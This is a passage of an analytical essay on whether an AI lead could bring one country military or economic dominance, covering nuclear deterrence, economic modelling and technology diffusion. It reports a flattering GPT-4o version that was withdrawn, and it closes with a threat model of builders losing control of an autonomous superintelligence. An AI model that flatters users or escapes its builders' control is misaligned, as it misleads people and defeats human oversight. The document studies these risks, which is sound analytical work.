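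The measured gaps don't settle whether self-improvement has begun to favour the leader. Epoch's estimate of the average lag grew from three months to four, and CAISI's graph shows America pulling away, which would be consistent with such an effect. But AISI found a shorter lag on cyber tasks in mid-2026 than in 2025. Stricter chip rules and better defences against distillation could also widen the gap without any self-improvement.

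Two things could still make self-improvement favour the leader more than past advances did. Automated researchers need chips to run on and to test their ideas, and American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The leader could also keep its best models for internal use, which would leave competitors with no outputs to distil and no public demonstration of what works. Knowledge could still spread through theft and staff changing jobs, but the follower might not know that it needed to hurry.

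A company that kept its best model private would also lose the income from selling it, and would need another way to pay for a great deal of computing. A government could cover the cost if it wanted the lead badly enough. The lead would still be temporary if the follower could start the same process a few months later, unless the leader used those months to stop the follower.

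## Whether a lead becomes military dominance

A country that was only months ahead could try to stop its rival by force before it lost its lead. Attacking a nuclear power would normally be suicidal, because the victim could destroy the attacker's cities in return. An AI lead could let one nuclear power dominate another only if it removed that danger.

### What nuclear weapons protect

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating effect. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how this protects a weak country in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population,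 and without nuclear weapons it would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power. Its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade, and the United States has not persuaded it to give them up despite having thousands more warheads.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's, but there is still a limit to what the United States can make Russia do. An AI lead that only made a country richer would have the same limit.

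Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, see three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroying all of its weapons at once, disabling the networks its leaders use to order a launch, and shooting down whatever it launches. An attacker could combine them.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine is quieter than the water around it. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

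AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how this could work. Radar satellites would look for the slight wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers to find even stationary submarines, at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines.

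Winter-Levy doubts that drones could reliably find submarines. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most can't operate for long. The other side could sabotage sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. An attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single one can carry up to 200 warheads.

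Even so, submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Tracking them did not disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges. The trucks are easy to destroy once found, and Pimpale thinks the same radar satellites could find them. But the satellites, the missiles and their crews would have to work together almost perfectly, and Fearon points out that the defender can keep adding decoys. Everyone knows where the missile silos are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and its missile may already have been launched.

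### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead block the order to retaliate. Fearon thinks countries could respond by separating their nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and using printed tables of random codes. Countries can also give orders in advance. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister saying what to do if an attack destroys the government.

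The defender would probably restore disabled communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Pimpale agrees that hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system, but he thinks an AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos does, could help confuse or delay it. Missiles fired from submarines on a low path can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so even a short delay might let the attacker destroy silo missiles before they can be launched. A delay would help much less against submarines, which can retaliate days later.

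### Intercepting what is left

Missile defence has usually been uneconomical because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. In Pimpale's example, the missile costs $1 million and the interceptor $10 million. If AI did most of the design and engineering work, the leader's interceptors might cost only $100,000, and it would make sense to build tens of thousands and station them in space.

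That would be a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, that would only make interceptors as cheap as missiles. A rich country could still win at that price by outspending its rival.

Even tenfold may be optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on production, including materials and technicians' wages. If AI made everything else free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects AI to make components cheaper too. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Reaching tenfold would therefore require savings throughout the supply chain.

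A perfect shield against missiles would also encourage countries to find other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

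### What survives of China's 620 warheads

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks weapons worldwide. Suppose an attack destroys 95 or 99 per cent of them, China can launch only half of the rest, and American defences have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each warhead launched.

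| Share destroyed | Warheads left | Warheads launched | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 31 | about 15 | about 96 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 6 | 3 | about 49 per cent |

If the United States carried out an almost miraculously successful attack on China and had defences far better than today's, it would still face about an even chance of losing a city. A single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city. It is hard to think of a gain that would be worth this risk.

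China may be more vulnerable on an ordinary day than its total number of warheads suggests. Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps up to 34 of the warheads are on operational forces, while China normally stores most of the others away from their missiles. A surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of the 34 would leave one or two ready to use. The attacker would also have to keep China from fitting the stored warheads to surviving missiles. This weakness may not last, because according to the Pentagon, China is developing an early-warning system and has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields.

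Disarming China would not give the United States world domination either. Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads by the same estimate, so destroying 99 per cent of them would still leave 44.

### Being confident enough to act

A leader would have to believe that all this would work the first time, without a full rehearsal. An attack that depends on 100 independent steps has about a 90 per cent chance of success if each step is 99.9 per cent likely to work, but only a 37 per cent chance if each is 99 per cent likely to work. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have no safe way to check the claim.

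According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the threshold is about 122 when π is 90 per cent and about 20 when π is 99 per cent. AI could therefore make war more tempting by raising π, even if π stayed below 100 per cent.

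The same paper claims that this protection disappears in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and the loser would have no second strike. The Lowy Institute article on the "suicide region" also concludes that deterrence would give way to pre-emption. Both assume that building AGI first would bring military dominance, which is disputed because China's submarines, for example, would still be at sea the day after America built AGI.

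The formula also compares attacking with peace, but a leader who thought the enemy was about to attack anyway might accept much worse odds. Fearon therefore thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is a greater danger than a planned bid for dominance.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. Dominating other countries should have been easier then than it would be with an AI lead over today's China, because nobody could retaliate with atomic bombs.

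The atomic monopoly helped America protect what it had. The government could bring most of its soldiers home and still promise to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade the following May.

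But the American nuclear monopoly did not loosen Stalin's control of Eastern Europe, where communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. It did not make him accept American terms for controlling atomic energy, or stop him from building his own bomb.

Some Americans wanted to use force to keep the monopoly. Soon after the war, General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons. But using force would have been hard in practice. America had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, with only around 30 aircraft that could drop them. It also knew little about where the Soviet bomb project was.

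In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people, but concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its ability to invade Western Europe. Many Americans found the idea of starting such a war repugnant. It also did not seem urgent before the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, because the CIA had thought that bomb would most probably come in 1953.

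*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that America kept a larger and better nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union through the 1950s. Even so, the Soviet Union became steadily harder to threaten.

A superintelligence might fix the problems that held America back. It could help find targets, design the missing weapons and run the factories that make them. It could also make smaller threats more believable. In 1948 nobody expected Truman to destroy a city over a minor dispute, but a leader with superintelligence might credibly threaten to switch off a country's electricity for an afternoon.

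Other differences favour the follower. China already has hundreds of nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its AI programme, while Stalin had none to protect his atomic programme. The leader in AI also has to consider whether its systems will pursue the goals it intends, a problem Truman did not have with atomic bombs.

### Advantages short of disarmament

An AI lead could still bring great military advantages without disarming anyone, because most disputes are not worth a nuclear war. India and Pakistan fought in 2025 although both have nuclear weapons. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI's director counts the conflict among the events that challenge the logic of nuclear deterrence. A country that won every dispute below the nuclear threshold could come to dominate its region.

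Good intelligence can bring such victories without a battle. During the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read the Japanese government's instructions to its negotiators and learned that Japan would accept six large warships for every ten American ones, although it was asking for seven. The American delegation held out for six. AI that could read a rival's secret messages might give a country this advantage in every negotiation.

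Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize or defend territory that its opponent does not consider vital. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces, and better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an invasion. He thinks the most important military effects might come from using AI to make a country's arms industry far more efficient. Disabling an enemy's military networks while keeping one's own secure could also help greatly, at least in the short run. If both sides could break into each other's networks, neither could be sure its plans would work, which might make both more cautious. He expects AI to favour defenders on land, since attacking troops have to move in the open.

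New weapons could also arrive faster than a rival can respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class missile submarine. Construction began in 2020, the first should be ready in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI produced decades of military science in a few years, the other side might find a way to defeat the submarine before it went on patrol.

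But the attacker would have to build hardware too, and being ahead in AI has not yet made that easy. America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over budget, according to Kristensen and Korda. To bring military dominance, an AI lead would have to speed up factories and testing as well as research.

More accurate missiles could weaken the moral barrier to a nuclear attack. A disarming strike during the Cold War would have killed tens of millions of people, largely through fallout. Pimpale thinks future missiles could be accurate enough to use very small warheads, cutting the deaths to tens of thousands. The worry predates modern AI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading nuclear scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending.

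Superintelligence might invent something nobody has thought of, and this is the hardest possibility to answer. An expert in 1900 could not have described the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima 45 years later. Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change her and Winter-Levy's conclusions about deterrence.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If AI might do anything, he says, racing makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He suggests that an AI could not break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

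These limits are sensible, but they leave many possibilities open. Fearon himself considers an AI that could brainwash the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, and admits that he does not know what anyone could do about it. So the third premise of the argument for racing might be true of some future superintelligence, but nobody can say how likely that is. The military effects that analysts can foresee fall well short of dominance.

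### Fear of a coming monopoly

Belief in a decisive AI lead could cause a war even if the belief was wrong. A preventive war is one that a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose the country that is behind values its present position at 100, life under its rival's monopoly at 20 and the result of attacking now at 50. If its leaders believe the monopoly will come with probability *p*, they value waiting at 100 − 80*p*, and attacking looks better to them once *p* is above 62.5 per cent.

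If those leaders trust their nuclear weapons to protect them, they might value life under the monopoly at 80. Waiting would then be worth at least 80, so they would never attack. A secure second strike therefore makes the follower both safer and less likely to attack. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a rival could undermine deterrence merely by appearing able to find the follower's submarines.

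The follower could attack data centres, chip factories, power stations or even researchers, with anything from malware to missiles. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China might instead let America get to AGI first, steal the results and try to make better use of them. In that case, an attack would destroy what China hoped to copy. Some strategists want to deter any bid for an AI monopoly by openly threatening to sabotage AI projects.

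Governments have considered preventive attacks before and decided against them. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could build a bomb. President Johnson chose not to. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

A frightened country might also keep its nuclear weapons ready to launch at short notice. Pimpale expects countries that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty,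 Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. He might have decided differently if he had had less time or a greater fear that his country would be disarmed.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when countries can't tell how close their rivals are. She wants to shorten it, with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. That openness is hard to achieve because a country that expects a monopoly has a strong reason to hide how close it is. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry and defences resilient enough to cope whoever reaches AGI first.

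What politicians say at home also affects these beliefs. When Bessent told Americans that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, he also gave Chinese officials a reason to fear an American lead.

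## Whether a lead becomes economic dominance

A country might also dominate others without disarming anyone, by growing so much faster that they could no longer compete. Its lead would have to make it richer, and the added wealth would have to widen that lead. Most discussion of this possibility rests on intuition, but the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models it mathematically.

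Sytsma calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage. Even a small lead is decisive if it keeps growing and the follower can't reverse it in time to matter, while a large lead that shrinks every year is only a first-mover advantage. He adds that a decisive lead would not automatically let a country coerce others, because coercion also depends on politics and deterrence.

### Four gaps between two economies

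Sytsma imagines a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks four gaps between them:

- The technology gap is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each worker, human or AI.
- The deployment gap is how much more labour the leader has per person once its AI workers are counted.
- The hardware gap is how much more compute the leader has for running AI.
- The capital gap is how much more the leader has per person of everything else that workers use, such as buildings and ordinary machines.

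Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the leader and follower are level. The gap in income per person is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. For example, a leader with technology twice as good and twice as much labour per person would at first have about 2.6 times the follower's income per person. Investors would then build more factories for the extra workers to use, and the ratio would rise to 4. If investment is slow, the follower has some time to catch up before the ratio rises that far.

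The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After that fades, copying and competition shrink the gaps while other forces widen them.

### Three ways to pull away

The simplest way for a lead to become economic dominance is through self-improving technology. If better AI speeds up the leader's AI research so much that the follower can't copy advances as fast as the leader makes them, the technology gap widens by itself.

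The gap can also widen when technology leaks steadily to the follower. Using AI in more hospitals and factories teaches developers how to improve it, and better AI is worth using in more places. Sytsma writes β for how strongly deployment improves technology and ρ for how strongly better technology increases deployment. If there is enough hardware, this loop makes the lead grow when

β × ρ > decay rate of the technology gap × decay rate of the deployment gap.

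Suppose both gaps stand at 10 and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year if left alone. The two decay rates multiply to 0.04, so the lead grows in the long run only if the product of β and ρ is larger than that. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and each gap loses 2 and gains 1 in the first year, falling to 9. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and each gap loses 2 and gains 3, rising to 11. One strong link is not enough if the other is too weak. With β at 0.9 and ρ at 0.03, the product is 0.027 and the lead eventually disappears.

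The third way is reinvestment in hardware. A country that runs out of chips can't deploy more AI, however good its models are. But it can spend its extra income on data centres, which let it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more. If μ is how strongly extra income adds to the hardware gap, the lead grows when β × μ is greater than the technology gap's decay rate × (the hardware gap's decay rate − μ). If both decay rates are 0.2 and μ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.02, so the lead shrinks when β is 0.1 (β × μ = 0.01) and grows when β is 0.3 (β × μ = 0.03).

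A chip shortage can therefore help either side. In one of Sytsma's examples, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and each gap shrinks by 15 per cent a year. With plentiful hardware the leader would pull away, because β times ρ (0.08) is more than the product of the two rates at which the gaps shrink (0.0225). A shortage holds the leader back. If the leader had more money to spend on hardware, the same shortage could keep the follower out.

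### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, covering 20 years each time. His results for the shortest and longest head starts were:

| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but stays under a hundredfold | Income gap reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
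| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly affected whether the leader pulled away, but it made extreme gaps more common. To go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. That gap would be similar to the one between the United States and some of the poorest countries in Africa today.

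Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, which took about ten years on average. Of the 82 runs without it, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two on the loop between deployment and learning alone. That loop seldom lasts by itself, because growing deployment soon uses up the available hardware.

In the remaining runs where the lead grew, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, which requires growing about 1.3 percentage points a year faster. Sytsma still counts these leads as decisive because they were growing. But American income per person is already about six times China's at market exchange rates, and American officials plainly don't think this has settled the competition.

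### How much the assumptions decide

The 40 and 60 per cent figures are shares of the assumptions that Sytsma sampled, not the leader's chances of becoming a hundred times richer. Nobody knows how likely each assumption is, and Sytsma says he is not making a forecast.

The range for the technology term, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50, matters most. If left alone, the technology gap shrinks when the term is negative and widens when it is positive. The term is positive in 62.5 per cent of draws, and in those draws the model's equations always make the lead grow. Most of the runs in which the leader pulled away therefore did so because of the range's endpoints. When the term was negative, slightly more than half of the draws ended with the lead shrinking.

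The published counts imply that about 78 per cent of runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Keeping those two rates fixed shows how much the headline result depends on the range:

| Share of draws with self-reinforcing technology | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (as sampled) | 51% |
| 25% | 24% |
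| 10% | 13% |
| None | 5% |

The simulations mostly restate the second premise of the argument for racing. If AI progress feeds on itself faster than it spreads, the leader will probably become enormously richer. Otherwise, extreme dominance is unlikely within 20 years. The evidence on self-improvement from 2026 is not yet enough to tell which is true.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would speed up software progress three- to sixfold. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy its advances. The result is how far the leader would pull ahead each year. But the model multiplies this result by the existing gap, so the leader pulls ahead faster and faster.

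With a term of 0.5 and nothing else affecting the gap, a leader whose technology was 10 per cent better would be a hundred times ahead in less than eight years, compared with almost 39 years with a term of 0.1. After 20 years with a term of 0.5, the ratio would have more than 900 digits. Sytsma accepts that his equations are only an approximation, and that the gap would level off at some very large size if followers caught up faster the further behind they were.

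The ranges also favour the loop between deployment and learning. Sytsma lets β and ρ go up to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them, while the opposing decay rates go no higher than 0.30 and 0.36. With plentiful hardware, the loop would therefore outpace decay in about 86 per cent of draws, even without self-reinforcing technology. The shortage of hardware stops the loop from producing many more extreme gaps.

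Another assumption is that AGI can replace people in every job. If people still had to do a tenth of all work, in fixed proportion to the rest, output could rise at most tenfold, just as an unautomated tenth limits the speed of research. Sytsma shows in an appendix that a decisive advantage is still possible if AGI is an imperfect substitute for people, but he works out the equations without rerunning the simulations.

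He also assumes that the leader keeps control of its AI, and he leaves out trade in goods and services. With trade, a follower could buy cheap products from the leader's AI-run factories, so it might become much richer than it is today even while falling far behind the leader.

Sytsma tested whether a follower could still stop the leader once the income gap had reached fivefold. Moderate restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 per cent of cases with it. This is partly because he set the restrictions to lower the technology term by only 0.04, which could seldom turn a positive term negative. If the United States led, China would have to restrict America's supplies. Sytsma also found, more generally, that acting early works better than acting forcefully later.

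### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

In the model each bloc is a single actor, but in reality companies develop and sell most AI. If one company came to control the market, its home country could collect much of the profit and might be able to cut other countries off from the company's AI.

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two could. A railway between two small towns is an example, because a second line would cost about as much as the first and the two would have to share the passengers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable AI models will tend towards natural monopoly. The usual reasoning is that training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Those customers may also supply data that improve the model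 and attract still more customers.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that matching a model soon becomes much cheaper than building it first. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, a better model from late 2024, at just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib accept the point, but note that anyone can now train a similar model without paying for that research again.

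They expect this to continue for two reasons. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, falling to an eighth after two years. Diminishing returns to computing power also make a slightly worse model far cheaper to train than the best one. Both would make it hard for the leading developer to keep a monopoly for long.

Training costs are also modest compared with the size of the market. Goldstein and Salib compare a speculative $1 billion cost for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. Prices have fallen, as they would in a competitive market. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that customers fed into o3, but only $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model.

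Goldstein and Salib doubt that customers' data give the biggest company much of an advantage. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that DeepSeek used for R1, which depends more on good problems than on many customers. Training too much on what customers like can make a model worse. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

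If they are right about data, β is small, which would weaken both of the slower routes in Sytsma's model. If developers learn nothing from deployment, neither the learning loop nor reinvestment in hardware can make a lead grow. But developers could learn more from an agent that spends a month doing a real job than from someone asking for a recipe. Goldstein and Salib accept that this might happen in manual trades, where an AI could learn by guiding an electrician. More hardware also helps research directly, a link that Sytsma leaves out to keep the model simple.

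Customers may not care much which company they use. Arbel and Tokson cite an internal Google memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" (a moat is a lasting barrier to competitors). They think people choose models partly for price, speed and reliability, so Chinese companies could compete even without the most capable models. They admit that both sides have strong arguments and that lasting barriers could still emerge.

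A country can dominate an industry even when its own companies compete with one another. In the nineteenth century, hundreds of cotton firms competed in Lancashire while Britain dominated world exports of cotton cloth. American AI companies could likewise compete fiercely with one another and still leave foreign companies far behind. The evidence from DeepSeek is more relevant to competition between countries, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company that followed American ones cheaply.

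If chip suppliers keep their market power, they could collect much of the money that AI earns, whichever country has the best models. Goldstein and Salib concede that the markets for chips and chipmaking look much more concentrated than the market for models. The leading chip manufacturer, TSMC, is Taiwanese, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch.

If no one had such power, most of the benefit would go to customers. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue but only a 1 per cent profit margin. Their combined profit would be $400 billion, or about 0.06 per cent of the world economy. The example is an illustration rather than a forecast of how AI could transform the economy without making the companies' home country dominant.

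### Countries that spread technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also thinks that using a technology matters more than inventing it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse". A country that only invents such a technology may gain less than one that uses it across its industries.

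Ding's earliest case is Britain's industrial revolution. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that iron machinery mattered more than the fast-growing cotton industry, which people usually credit. Iron machinery spread gradually through the whole British economy, and British firms adopted it on a larger scale than their Dutch and French rivals did.

America later overtook Britain partly with technology that others had invented. Henry Bessemer patented a cheap steelmaking process in England in 1856, and by 1890 the United States was making more steel than Britain. In the 1980s Japanese companies took most of the world market for memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. But American firms made more use of computers in shops, banks and offices, and American productivity grew faster than Japan's in the late 1990s.

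Spreading a technology takes time and many competent people. Electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and about half around 1920. Ding therefore thinks a country's supply of ordinary engineers matters more than a few brilliant inventors. If AI is similar, a six-month lead in models would matter little compared with the years it takes to reorganise hospitals and factories.

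Poorer countries do not always catch up, however. In the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, British income per person was about three times China's in 1820 and about 15 times in 1950. China could in principle have bought British machines for most of that time, but war and weak government, among other things, prevented it from industrialising. Ding's theory can explain this as a failure to spread technology, but China still fell further behind for more than a century, and Britain used its advantage to force China to open its ports.

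Critics see the theory's treatment of politics as a weakness. Daniel Drezner titles his contribution to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a collection of reviews, "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Politics is hard to ignore in the case of AI because governments already decide who may buy the best chips, and a country can't spread a technology through its economy if it can't get enough of the machines that run it.

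### Who is using AI

Ding's argument does not necessarily favour China, even though China's "AI Plus" plan concentrates on adoption. In a 2023 paper that ChinaTalk describes, he found China much weaker at spreading technology than people usually assume. He told The Wire China that the United States is better at this than China.

Figures on AI use do not show a clear leader. At the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025. The surveys use different questions, and the American one includes smaller firms, so the gap means little. Use varies much more within Europe, from about 5 per cent of firms in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark.

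China's most prominent figure covers individuals rather than firms. An official internet agency reported that 602 million people, about 43 per cent of the population, were using generative AI by December 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was far lower, at about 16 per cent of working-age people in China, compared with 28 per cent in the United States and 44 per cent in France. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, so it has less information about the use of Chinese apps.

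If Microsoft's figures are roughly right, the French use AI considerably more than Americans do, even though Americans build most of it. This supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it. But none of these figures measures how much AI changes the work. A firm where one clerk uses a chatbot to write emails may count the same as one that has redesigned its whole business.

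### Whether AGI would break the pattern

AGI might spread much faster than electricity did. Factories electrified slowly partly because people had to learn about motors and redesign buildings around them. An AGI could do much of the learning and redesigning itself, so Ding's ordinary engineers might no longer be scarce. It could also help design its successor. The past could therefore be a poor guide, though hospitals would still need regulators' approval and factories would still need new machines.

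A company that owns an AGI might also keep it for its own use, designing drugs and writing software with it instead of renting it to drug and software companies. Other countries would then be unable to adopt it. But a competitor a few months behind could rent its own system to everyone the leader had refused.

Faster spread would also help followers. If an AGI could install itself in American factories, a slightly older open-weight model could probably do much the same in Chinese ones. The countries would then differ mainly in how many AI workers they could run, and America's sevenfold advantage in computing power would let it run more.

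Suppose two countries each have 100 million human workers, and one AI worker can replace any human worker. If the leader's chips can run 70 million AI workers and the follower's can run 10 million, the leader has only about 1.5 times as much labour. If both countries have a hundred times as many chips, the leader has 7.1 billion workers and the follower has 1.1 billion, a ratio of about 6.5. The ratio stays below seven as long as both countries' chip stocks grow at the same rate. China's ability to make its own chips could therefore matter more to its economic position than reaching AGI a few months late.

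## Whether the winner would control what it had built

Forecasts of military or economic dominance usually assume that the leading country's AI does what the country wants. Sytsma assumes this in his model, and it is the fourth premise of the argument for racing.

### The self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who believes in the prize should also consider racing for it extremely dangerous. They accept two of their opponents' assumptions without defending them: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. From these assumptions they conclude that a rival may go to war to stop the project, the builders may lose control of the AI, and whoever commands it may take over the country that built it.

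Their argument about control has six steps:

1. A system that gives a decisive advantage can overwhelm the armed forces of a great power.
2. Such a system would probably pursue goals and act without waiting for people, since autonomy is part of what makes it useful in war.
3. If its builders lost control of it, it would threaten them as much as their enemies.
4. To be decisive, it would have to beat every other advanced AI too. That probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual improvement.
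5. A sudden jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and the old methods may fail on a far more capable system.
6. Racing gives governments a reason to move people and money from control to capability.

Steps 1 to 3 are about how bad losing control would be, and steps 4 to 6 are about how likely it is. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on the actual probability and claim only that it is higher if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't. In one summary they call the probability high, but the argument doesn't show that, since a risk of one in a thousand would still be small if it doubled.

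The modest version still matters because it means the leader is less likely to keep control in the cases where it could dominate. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI progress will be sudden. If it is, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of being able to dominate and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of keeping control. If progress is gradual, those chances are 10 and 90 per cent. Overall, the leader has a 78 per cent chance of keeping control. In the cases where it could dominate, that chance falls to 60 per cent, because three-quarters of those cases involve sudden progress.

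Racing can still be rational. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, but it would hold back if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the security dilemma.

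### An advantage that nobody owns

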